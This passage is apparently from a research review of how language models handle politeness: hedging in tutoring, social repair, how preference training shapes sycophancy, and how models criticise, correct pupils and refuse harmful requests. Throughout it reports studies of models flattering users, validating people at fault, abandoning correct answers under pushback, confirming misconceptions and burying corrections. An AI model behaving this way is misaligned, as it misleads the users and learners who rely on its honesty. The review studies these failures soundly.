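More capable language models have also done poorly at predicting what a tutor will do. In *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) tested GPT-4o and a fine-tuned Llama 3 on teaching moves such as probing a pupil's reasoning or giving the answer. In one set of dialogues, where a language model played the pupils, the best F1 was 0.57 for labelling a move the tutor had already made and 0.49 for predicting the next one. On an algebra forum with 16 kinds of move, the best scores were 0.69 and 0.27, respectively. These scores are averages over all kinds of move, so they aren't directly comparable with the hedge scores.

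Labels for the earlier moves in a dialogue sometimes made the next move easier to predict. In the first collection, Llama 3 scored 0.33 with the dialogue alone and 0.49 with the labels added. Much of this gain came from simple regularities in the labels, since a basic statistical model that used only the last two moves reached 0.43. On the forum, the labels made almost no difference.

Scores are low partly because tutors could often reasonably either hedge or not. If tutors hedge in 30% of one fifth of their turns and in 6% of the rest, a program given these exact probabilities would get its best F1, about 0.39, by hedging throughout the first group and nowhere else.

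The more basic problem is that predicting a tutor's choice is different from finding the better reply. Let $s$ be the social state and $Y$ some result that matters, such as whether the pupil keeps trying. A hedge is worth adding when

$$\Delta(s) = E[Y \mid \text{hedge}, s] - E[Y \mid \text{plain}, s] > 0$$

where $E$ is the average result if we assign hedged or plain wording to otherwise similar pupils. Abulimiti and colleagues estimated something else, the probability that a tutor hedges in state $s$. The two agree only if tutors hedge where it helps. Imagine that tutors hedge 20% of the time with pupils who are doing well, where it makes no difference, and 10% of the time with pupils who have just failed, where it keeps many of them going. A perfect predictor of these tutors would recommend more hedges for the wrong pupils. The positive effect of correct answers in the Shapley analysis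 makes this more than a theoretical worry.

Current models that are better at predicting a listener's mental state can also be worse at choosing the reply that works. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills on 200 threads from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Models forecast the poster's belief, emotion and intent, choosing from four options for each, before seeing the poster's response. Separately, they picked which of two replies had changed the poster's mind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best forecaster, with 83% for belief and 59% for emotion, but Qwen-3.5-397B picked the successful reply more often (76% against 71.5%). DeepSeek V4-Pro forecast all three mental states at least as well as its two predecessors, yet it picked the successful reply in only 62% of threads, compared with 69% for V3.2. That gap is just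 14 threads, and persuading someone is not the same as sparing their feelings, but the result suggests that a more accurate social state would not automatically lead to better replies.

### Repair after a misstep

A system that can't reliably predict when to soften might instead notice when it has given offence. *Social Repair* (Abulimiti and Maraev, SemDial 2025) gives a formal model of how people do this. In the model, each speaker has a set of social beliefs about the interaction, such as that customers should greet the baker, and an interpretation function, $\epsilon$, which turns an utterance into its social meaning.

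In Abulimiti and Maraev's main example, a customer in a French bakery asks for two croissants and a baguette without saying hello. The baker's interpretation of the request, $\epsilon(p_1)$, is incompatible with the baker's belief about greetings. The baker answers "Bonjour", smiles and waits, which they treat as a protest. The customer recognises the protest and says "Bonjour" too, and the baker serves the order.

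The customer's response is what they call accommodation, where the offender accepts the other person's expectation. The offender can also try calibration, which means changing how the other person understood the remark. In a recorded discussion about drug use in poor areas, for example, someone accused of being patronising replies that they didn't mean to be. Or the offender can ignore the protest, like the doctor in another recording who calls a patient "daft" and carries on as the patient tries to explain. A tutor whose pupil objects to a blunt instruction would have the same three options.

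This adds to the prediction study, whose features described behaviour and ratings of rapport but not what either pupil expected of the other or whether one had violated the other's expectations. Abulimiti and Maraev have so far only worked through examples by hand, without building or testing a system. They leave open how to compute $\epsilon$. Computing it would involve much of what the face-act classifiers do, with less help from fixed labels. They suggest adding probabilities, since people are often ambiguous on purpose.

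Repair in their model also begins with a protest that the other person can observe, but embarrassed people often don't protest. If a pupil trailed off, a tutor using this model would still have to work out whether the pupil was embarrassed or just unsure of the algebra.

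## How preference training changed the mismatch

The 2023 tutoring models learned by copying what teenagers had said. Chatbot developers usually add a later stage of training, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People may prefer a softer reply to a blunt one even when both follow from the conversation, so this stage should help with missing hedges. It might also teach a model to please people when they need to hear something unwelcome.

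### Scoring replies instead of copying them

In preference training, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to give every reply a score. It usually treats the probability that a rater prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$ as

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply one point ahead wins 73% of the time.

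The chatbot then learns to earn high scores without drifting too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of this training. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the chatbot's probabilities over replies, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original model's, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are. A larger $\beta$ means more pressure towards high scores, though some papers use $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, which reverses its meaning. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the reward model during training, and direct preference optimisation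 (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly from the raters' choices.

The human's reply no longer appears in the formula. It has an influence only through the original model, which did learn by imitation. The probabilities that maximise the objective are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. Take the earlier example in which tutors hedged 30% of the time, and suppose that raters prefer the hedged version in 73% of comparisons, a lead of one point. With $\beta = 1$, the chatbot hedges 54% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$, 90%. Greedy decoding, which never hedged in the original example, would now hedge every time. The chatbot learns which pupils need a hedge only if the raters' choices depend on that too.

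Raters also usually judge each reply on its own and straight away. Suppose someone asks whether they were wrong to shout at their daughter. A reassuring reply gains them 2 points now but loses them 3 later, because they never apologise. A frank reply gains them 1 point now and 2 later. The frank reply is better overall, with a total of 3 points against −1, but a rater who considers only the immediate effect has a 73% chance of preferring the reassurance. Training on such choices favours saving the user's face now over serving their later interests, and a larger $\beta$ makes this bias worse.

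Raters may reward a chatbot for endorsing a user's view even when they don't share it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some may favour the reply that feels more supportive or saves the user's face. Others may hold the same mistaken belief as the user. If they do, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues do not test.

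The researchers prove that training, at its optimum, makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's replies, where $r$ is the reward score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation pressure. Under light pressure, agreeing with a user's false belief becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average score than correcting ones. To find out how often they do, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest.

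So these reward models favoured correction more often than not. But the questions had known answers, and a rater has much less to check in a reply to someone describing a family quarrel.

### Finished chatbots compared with people

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three ways in which a listener checks or shows understanding: clarification ("Do you mean...?"), follow-up questions and acknowledgement ("I see"). They sampled 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and requests for charity donations. GPT-3.5 then wrote its own version of every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the same history, and GPT-4 labelled the results. The table gives the share of turns that contained each act in the first two collections:

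| Act | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | Lessons: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Across all three collections, GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain these acts. Part of the gap in acknowledgements comes from the definition, which counts only turns that do nothing but acknowledge. In one example, a person is sad that their friends resent them for changing jobs. The human supporter asks whether the person is happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 shows concern by saying it can understand why they feel down and offering reassurance, but it doesn't ask anything more about their feelings.

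*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive preservation of the user's face. It tests for four forms. Validation means reassuring users that their feelings or views are right. Indirectness means hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. Framing means accepting the assumptions in the question, and moral sycophancy means siding with whoever is asking. An earlier version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), covered five behaviours and eight models, so its figures are not interchangeable with those in *ELEPHANT*.

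The 2026 version covers 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply showed a given behaviour, and agreed with human annotators in at least 83% of cases. A model's score is the share of its replies that show the behaviour minus the share of human replies that do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models offered validation in an average of 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

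Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. In all of these posts, readers had blamed the poster. The models still validated the poster 50 percentage points more often than the top human comment did, and were indirect 57 points more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, validated the poster about as often as the commenters did and accepted the poster's framing less often.

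Hedging counts against a model here, whereas the 2023 tutoring models hedged too little. But the human replies used for comparison come from anonymous strangers on a forum for judging people's behavior, where one of the top comments begins "YTA big time here" ("you're the asshole"). A tutor that blunt would drive pupils away. The 57-point gap shows that chatbots are much less direct than these commenters, but not how direct they should be.

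The test of moral sycophancy mostly avoids this problem by comparing a model with itself. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other side. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had said "you know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks if she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o told both that they were not at fault. On average, models cleared both sides in 48% of the pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for the smallest Llama. Some of these pairs of verdicts may be more consistent than they look, because a retelling can omit or soften what made its narrator look bad, and the model had no option to say that nobody was at fault.

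Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, applied the same ideas to two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 300 requests for relationship advice in eight versions each, and followed every reply with "Are you sure?" According to human annotators, GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in 17–31% of its first replies, depending on the version, and in 12–25% of its second replies. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 28–38% of replies in both rounds. The follow-up question also made GPT-5 Mini less reassuring. For requests phrased as plain statements, validation fell from 64% to 25%.

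However, the labels depend heavily on the judge. Human annotators found indirectness in 79% of GPT-5 Mini's first replies to those plain statements, while Gemini found it in 23% and Claude 3 Haiku in 99%. Because the judges disagree this much, small differences between models mean little. Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the chat interface with the programming interface that most benchmarks use.

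All of these comparisons use finished models, which differ from people and from each other in many ways besides preference training. They show that chatbots often save face where people would not, but they can't show which stage of training is responsible.

### Politeness as a balance of three goals

A score for validation or indirectness doesn't reveal what a speaker gives up in exchange. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a formula that Yoon and colleagues had developed in 2020 to explain polite speech in people. A speaker with true opinion $s$ chooses utterance $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, where

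$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\log P_L(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_L[V(s)\mid u] + \omega_{\text{pre}}\log P_L(\varphi \mid u)$$

The first term is informational utility, which is higher when the listener $L$ is more likely to infer the speaker's real opinion. The second is social utility, the value to the listener of the opinion they infer. The third is presentational utility, which depends on how the speaker comes across. The balance the speaker wants to project is $\varphi$, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). The three weights $\omega$ set how much each goal matters, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker picks the best option.

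Suppose a friend's cake deserves one star out of five, and the speaker wants to seem both honest and kind. The numbers here are invented:

| Reply | Chance the listener infers one star | Stars the listener expects | Chance of seeming honest and kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

With $\alpha = 3$ and weights of 0.3 on information, 0.2 on social value and 0.5 on presentation, the speaker says "It wasn't amazing" 78% of the time. If the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the speaker says "It was terrible" 84% of the time. If social value gets the 0.8 instead, the speaker says the cake was amazing 99% of the time. People who try to be both informative and kind tend to choose indirect negatives like "It wasn't amazing", as the first set of weights predicts.

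Murthy and colleagues gave models similar scenes with eight possible replies and worked out which weights best explained the choices. Without instructions about goals, models that reasoned before answering projected a more informative balance than models that didn't. The difference was 0.23 on the $\varphi$ scale with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 with a medium one. Reasoning may have made the models franker, but training could also explain the gap, because for OpenAI and Google the version without reasoning was a different model (GPT-4o against o4-mini, for instance). When the same model was given a small or a medium budget, the balance did not detectably differ.

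Murthy and colleagues also proposed that sycophancy can be identified by a heavy weight on appearing kind and little weight on either informing listeners or improving how they feel. The models showed this pattern when told to make the person feel good, most clearly when they had a small reasoning budget. Reasoning can apparently make models more flattering as well as more candid. Because the instruction asked for flattery, the result does not show what the models do by default.

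### Following models through training

Preference data slightly favour saving face. In 1,445 pairs of replies to requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues found validation in 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the others, and indirectness in 58% and 54%. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection for training helpful and harmless assistants, they found indirectness in 47% of the preferred replies and 41% of the others. In neither dataset did the two groups differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. Shaikh and colleagues found that UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated preferences, disfavours asking questions, which appeared in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of the others.

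Even a slight preference for validation can make a model validate users much more often. If the two replies in a pair are independent, validation rates of 38% and 33% mean that when only one reply validates the user, it wins about 55% of the time, a lead of 0.22 points. With $\beta = 10$, under the formula for the best probabilities, that lead would raise validation from 22%, the human rate in *ELEPHANT*, to 72%, the chatbots' rate. Real training may stop well short of that optimum.

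Shaikh and colleagues followed one model, Mistral 7B, through supervised fine-tuning, which applies the next-utterance objective to example conversations with an assistant, and then through DPO on UltraFeedback. At ten points in each stage, they measured how often the model's clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements came in the same places as the human supporters'. Agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning, but it fell for all three acts during DPO (correlations with training time were between −0.70 and −0.89).

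Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%. In this run, DPO had a clearer effect on where these acts occurred than on how often. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, both frequency and agreement fell.

DPO can also make a model less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on pairs in which the preferred reply affirmed the user only where a person had done so. Before training aimed at validation, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did on general advice; afterward, it did so 12 points less often. Training aimed at framing had almost no effect. A truthfulness adjustment reduced validation in a larger Llama, and rewriting the user's question in the third person cut GPT-4o's excess validation on the Reddit posts from 76 points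 to 32. Neither method did much to stop models from accepting the user's framing. The DPO result comes close to isolating the effect of training because it compares the same model before and after. It suggests that whether preference training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on what the pairs reward.

The most direct test of the blame placed on preference training is by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They scored three open models at every major stage, using *ELEPHANT* and two other tests. The figures below average four face-saving rates from *ELEPHANT*, without subtracting the human rate:

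| Model | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | As released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. Across all three tests, preference training raised the scores in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Part of the first jump may come from the prompt, because the pretrained models received a plain question-and-answer format instead of a chat. But this difference in format doesn't affect the small changes in the next column.

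If this holds more widely, chatbots learned most of their face-saving by imitation, as the tutoring models did from teenagers. Preferences could still be the original source. As Yang and colleagues point out, larger models that had already had preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and a small model that learns to imitate their replies also learns their face-saving.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain why earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of models from five families for two kinds of sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. In the first, the prompt includes someone's wrong answer. Every pretrained model already deferred to such answers, and more to a professor's than to those of a stranger with a poor record. In the second, the user objects after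 the model has answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from.

The second situation poses a greater threat to the user's face, because a model that stands by its answer is telling the user they are wrong. This behaviour was also already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then decreased it in the Tülu models and increased it in the OLMo models.

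Murthy and colleagues trained models with all eight combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on information, while training on HH-RLHF mostly increased the weight on social value. The starting model made a larger difference than the dataset or the algorithm, and these weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues link the lasting difference between starting models to pretraining, but they used versions already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so that fine-tuning could be just as responsible.

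Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, counted hedges directly. They took four chat models that different training recipes had produced from the same pretrained Llama, and had them reply to each other in forum threads. The rates are for the last paragraph of each reply, and the ranges cover the four possible partners:

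| Recipe | Replies with a hedge |
|---|---|
| Meta's own | 34–40% |
| Tülu, up to DPO | 20–28% |
| Tülu, with a further stage that rewards checkable answers | 21–29% |
| Imitation of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 | 16–34% |

The models share a starting point, so their differences in hedging come from later training. But each recipe combines an algorithm, data and a format, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The two Tülu versions differ by one training stage and hedged about equally often. The last model hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but in 16% of its replies to either Tülu model. Zhang and colleagues identified hedging with a list of 18 softening cues, which agreed only moderately with an AI judge on these models, so modest differences between recipes may not mean much.

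### Whether the 2023 diagnosis still fits

Abulimiti and colleagues described models that left out hedges where tutors had used them. When giving general advice, today's chatbots have roughly the opposite fault, protecting users' face more often than people do. The 2023 explanation, that coherence takes priority over tact, also fits these chatbots poorly. Supervised fine-tuning has the same kind of objective as the tutoring models had, yet it accounted for most of the increase in face-saving that Yang and colleagues measured after pretraining. The most likely difference is in the examples, since teenage tutors hedged in 14% of their turns, whereas the replies used to train an assistant probably contain some reassurance much of the time.

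One part of the diagnosis still applies. It is evidently easier to change how much face-saving a chatbot does than to make it suit the occasion. Abulimiti and colleagues could get models to hedge, but not necessarily where a hedge was needed, and later attempts to adjust chatbots by instruction had the same problem. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask and acknowledge more, follow-up questions in the support conversations rose from 11% of turns to 42%, well above the human 28%, but agreement with the human supporters about where to ask stayed low (a kappa of 0.26). Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less sycophantic "when it is appropriate to do so". On posts by people at fault, its excess validation rose from 76 points to 92, while its acceptance of their framing dropped to 43 points below the commenters'.

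Most of this evidence comes from advice and quizzes, so it is a poor guide to how models would respond to a pupil stuck on an equation. Researchers could check this directly by running preference-trained models on the test turns from the 2023 experiment. They would have to count unnecessary hedges separately, because a chatbot that hedged at every turn would still get a fairly high F1 for hedges.

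## How recent models criticise, correct and refuse

Criticism, correction and refusal all threaten the listener's face. A chatbot that gives advice can often avoid saying anything unwelcome, but this is harder when someone asks for its opinion of a bad poem, states something false or wants help with a crime. Researchers have studied how recent models handle all three situations. A model can soften its reply too little or too much, or soften the wrong part.

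### Criticism of other people's work

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins reused the scenarios behind Yoon and colleagues' formula for polite speech. In one example, someone who has just given a presentation asks an expert how it went. The scenario states the expert's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and usually a goal of informing the person, making them feel good, or both.

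In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for the best Llama model, but 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the smallest Llama. Like people, the better models tended to say that a hopeless performance "wasn't terrible" when they had to be both honest and kind. But people spread their choices over several replies, while a model nearly always picked the same one.

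Zhao and Hawkins report that models matched people less well when the goal was purely to inform, because they sometimes softened their replies where people said "It was bad." In the paper's appendix, the ordinary correlation for Llama 3.3 70B was lower for informing (0.70) than for kindness (0.88), but the rank correlation was higher (0.77 against 0.58). The other large open models show the same reversal. When they had to inform, these models seem to have put the replies in roughly the right order but misjudged how much more likely one was than another.

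In the second experiment, people and models wrote their own replies. A separate group of 156 people compared the replies in pairs and preferred the model's 66% of the time. The preference was strongest, at 72%, when the goal was to inform. Raters preferred a reply written for the stated goal to one written for a different goal 75% of the time when models wrote the replies and 66% when people did. By this measure, the models adapted to the goal at least as well as the human writers.

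The models differed from people mainly when the work was good. Zhao and Hawkins sorted the replies by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies, with two language models as annotators and a manual check of the labels. As the ratings rose, people used fewer hedges and other distancing strategies, but models kept using them. For a poem worth two hearts out of three, one person wrote "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." A model wrote "I liked most of it but there's definitely room for improvement". The model's reply is arguably more useful, since a two-heart poem does have room for improvement.

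Constant caution is a problem because listeners treat hedges as evidence. Suppose half of all analyses are sound, and a human reviewer hedges about 80% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones. An analysis that gets a hedged verdict then has an 11% chance of being sound. If a model hedges about 80% of the unsound ones and 60% of the sound ones, the chance is 43%. Someone who reads the model's hedges as they would a person's will think much good work is bad. Zhao and Hawkins give the example of "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which could point to hidden weaknesses or just be how the system expresses approval.

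The measured difference between people's and models' strategies was small, though, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.023 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The replies that raters preferred did not differ significantly in strategy from the ones they rejected, so the extra caution apparently did not affect their choices. Raters were also judging feedback on somebody else's work, and the person who wrote the poem might react differently.

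### Correcting pupils' mathematics

Tutors have less choice than critics about what to mention, because they have to make pupils aware of their mistakes. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun analysed 2,444 replies to pupils' errors in 296 school mathematics dialogues. Expert tutors and seven models replied to every error, and novice tutors replied to 76. Human annotators had scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it recognised the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what to do next.

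The larger models came close to the experts in total score. A classifier rated all the models' replies as more polite than the experts', while novices were about as polite as experts. The researchers then compared replies to the same error and estimated how each feature related to the total score, holding the others constant. Politeness had a coefficient of −0.160 (95% interval −0.265 to −0.055). If they kept the score in points, a reply one standard deviation more polite scored about 0.16 points lower out of 8. Pressing the pupil to get the answer right had a much larger coefficient, 0.586.

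When Abdulsalam and Aroyehun analysed the four scores separately, politeness was negatively associated only with making clear what to do next. Brown and Levinson's theory would lead us to expect this, because "You could perhaps look at that step again" respects the pupil's freedom to act partly by leaving the next action open. The experts also had their greatest advantage over the other tutors on this score, and GPT-4 was comparatively weak on it.

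But the result doesn't show that politeness made any reply worse. The analysis compared different tutors' replies to the same error, so a tutor who was both more polite and worse at teaching would produce the same pattern. None of the four scores measured the pupil's feelings or willingness to continue, so tact could hardly have raised a reply's score. Madaio and colleagues instead measured how many problems pupils solved, and found that pupils tutored by strangers solved more if the tutors hedged more.

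The politeness classifier is also imprecise. The researchers checked it on the 25 replies it scored highest and the 25 it scored lowest, which should have been easy cases. It scored a reply that a person had labelled polite above one not labelled polite only 74% of the time. One of the highest-scoring replies from a model begins "Great job summarizing the main points of the lesson!" and offers to review any questions. That reply fails because it contains no correction, and making it blunter wouldn't help.

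### When the pupil asks not to hear it

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a test called EduFrameTrap to find out whether a tutoring model stays "kind-but-correct" when a pupil resists correction. It contains 360 common misconceptions from six subjects. A simulated pupil states one, the model replies, the pupil pushes back, and the model replies again. The pupil may use advanced jargon that doesn't belong in the lesson, appeal to an authority ("my notes say I'm right") or ask not to be corrected ("please don't tell me I'm wrong").

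The table shows how often each model's last reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction:

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea to save face | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models failed about 14% of the time overall, but in different situations. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to pleas and authority, and Claude to jargon. The pupil's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2, but Claude gave way to jargon more often when the pupil sounded unsure (27%) than when they sounded more confident (12–14%).

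The 14% is probably too low. GPT-5.2 and Claude also served as the judges, and GPT-5.2 found no failures among its own replies, while Claude found failures in 14.1% of those replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disagreements and decided that 520 were failures. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and found 10 more failures that both judges had passed. If the same share applies to all the roughly 4,000 replies on which the judges agreed, the overall failure rate is about 23%. Because the sample is so small, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 30%. However, Kasneci and Kasneci had designed the test and were arguing that the problem is serious, so independent reviewers might have been more lenient.

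The judges scored only the last reply, so the results don't show how often the model had first corrected the pupil and then backed down. The results also don't show how human tutors would have handled the same pupils. EduFrameTrap tests the "correct" part of "kind-but-correct" much better than the "kind" part, because the judges had labels for several ways of giving in but none for harshness. A tutor that answered every plea with "No, you're wrong" could have passed.

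Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that softening a correction can be good teaching, since strong correction discourages some learners. They accept that tact and hedging are often appropriate, and object only when the tutor confirms the misconception or makes it unclear that it is wrong. By that standard, a tutor may say "I think that's wrong, and it's a very common mistake", but not "That's right in a sense".

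### Corrections that readers miss

Even when a model objects, it may not make its point clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages on false statements made from multiple-choice exam questions. In some prompts, the user asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student revising for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for papers about it. The student and professor had not asked for a correction, so correcting them is more of an imposition.

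In reply to the students and professors, models objected to the false statement 65.3% of the time. Many objections were indirect, such as saying the claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all these replies, the model both objected to the statement and affirmed it, usually affirming it first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. A typical reply was about 47 lines long, with the objection in two or three of them.

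The researchers then showed some of the replies to 300 crowdworkers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Participants rated how accurate a statement was, read a reply and picked the best search terms from it, and then rated the statement again. Each person saw five replies of one kind, which contained either an explicit refutation, only indirect objections, affirmation followed by indirect objections, or affirmation alone.

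Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even then, participants gave a final rating of inaccurate less than half the time (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German). After purely indirect objections, they did so about 29% of the time in both languages. The study used replies selected to have the key phrases in the first fifth of the text, so readers might miss them even more often in ordinary use.

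Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, the only replies that significantly changed beliefs were those that affirmed the statement first and then objected indirectly. This difference may not reflect a cultural preference, because the Chinese participants read different statements and replies and were more educated on average. Each group also had only about 25 people. The replies came from real model outputs, so those with explicit refutations may have been clearer in other ways. I trust the English and German results more, because they agree with each other and with *Pushback in a Haystack*'s account of earlier research on instructional texts, which recommends plain cues such as "This is incorrect".

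The models often had the knowledge to object, but most objected less often when the student or professor made a statement than when asked directly to check it. Starting a model's output with "Wait a minute" led to more objections, in some models as many as when they were asked to check, but it also led to some objections to true statements.

### Refusing harmful requests

When models refuse a harmful request, they do so clearly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, four of which were versions of others in the set with reasoning mode switched on. The models refused 77% of the time. The researchers used a language model to label the refusals, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 replies.

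Ninety percent of the refusals were explicit, as in "I can't help with that," and none contained a hedge. The models gave ethical or legal reasons in about 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%. Judging by the rates for each model, they told users that what they wanted was wrong in about 62%. They made up for refusing mainly with other help, which they offered in 55% of refusals and provided in 39%.

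The absence of hedges depends partly on how they are defined. Li and colleagues counted only phrases that make the refusal itself sound uncertain, such as "I don't think I can do this", and put apologies in a separate category. In the peer-tutoring data, "I'm sorry but" counted as a hedge. The rates for each model imply that about 22% of the refusals contained an apology, so a fair number were hedged by the tutoring definition. But apologies have become rare in refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models, falling from more than 90% in models from early 2024 to 0–4% in those from early 2026.

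Li and colleagues describe human refusals as much gentler than the models', but no people answered the same 200 prompts. The comparison rests on earlier research into how people say no, which treats apologies, hedges and explanations as normal ways to soften a refusal. People have reason to sound reluctant when they turn down a dinner invitation, but they probably wouldn't hedge if a stranger asked them where to stab a person to cause the most damage, as one of the prompts does. So the results show that models refuse bluntly, but not that they refuse more bluntly than people would in response to the same prompts.

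There is also a good case for blunt refusals. "I don't think I can do this" suggests that asking again might work, and an apology may imply that the request was reasonable. A refusal can be clear without judging the person who asked. Li and colleagues accept that refusals of harmful requests must be clear, and even that requests for help with violence might deserve condemnation. They mainly object to moralising where it could do harm.

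Refusals of self-harm requests are the most worrying. About 40% described the request or its purpose as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude and people who make these requests may already feel ashamed. The models did adapt to the topic, since these refusals showed more empathy and less condemnation than those in any other category. The category contains only 15 prompts, and nobody measured how users felt about the replies.

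Sympathy can also be insulting. Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the question about stabbing with an apology, a refusal and a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts about harming others. The researchers' scheme labels this as empathy, but the suggestion also implies that the user may be dangerous or ill. Counting soothing phrases would put the reply among the gentler refusals.

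### What to soften

A general tendency to be too soft or too blunt does not easily explain these results. The refusal study included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which *ELEPHANT* also found very indirect when giving advice. Models clearly change their manner with the situation. Making them blunter everywhere might improve their praise and corrections, but it could make refusals to people in distress worse, and making them gentler everywhere would have the opposite problem.

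The more useful distinction is between how a message is worded and what it says. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models objected to a false statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend, so the source affected whether they made a correction as well as how they worded it. In EduFrameTrap, a plea to save face sometimes changed the answer. Neither the source nor the plea makes the statement less false, so they justify rewording the correction but not dropping it. Refusals have the reverse problem, because the model usually holds to its decision but often adds an unnecessary judgement of the user.

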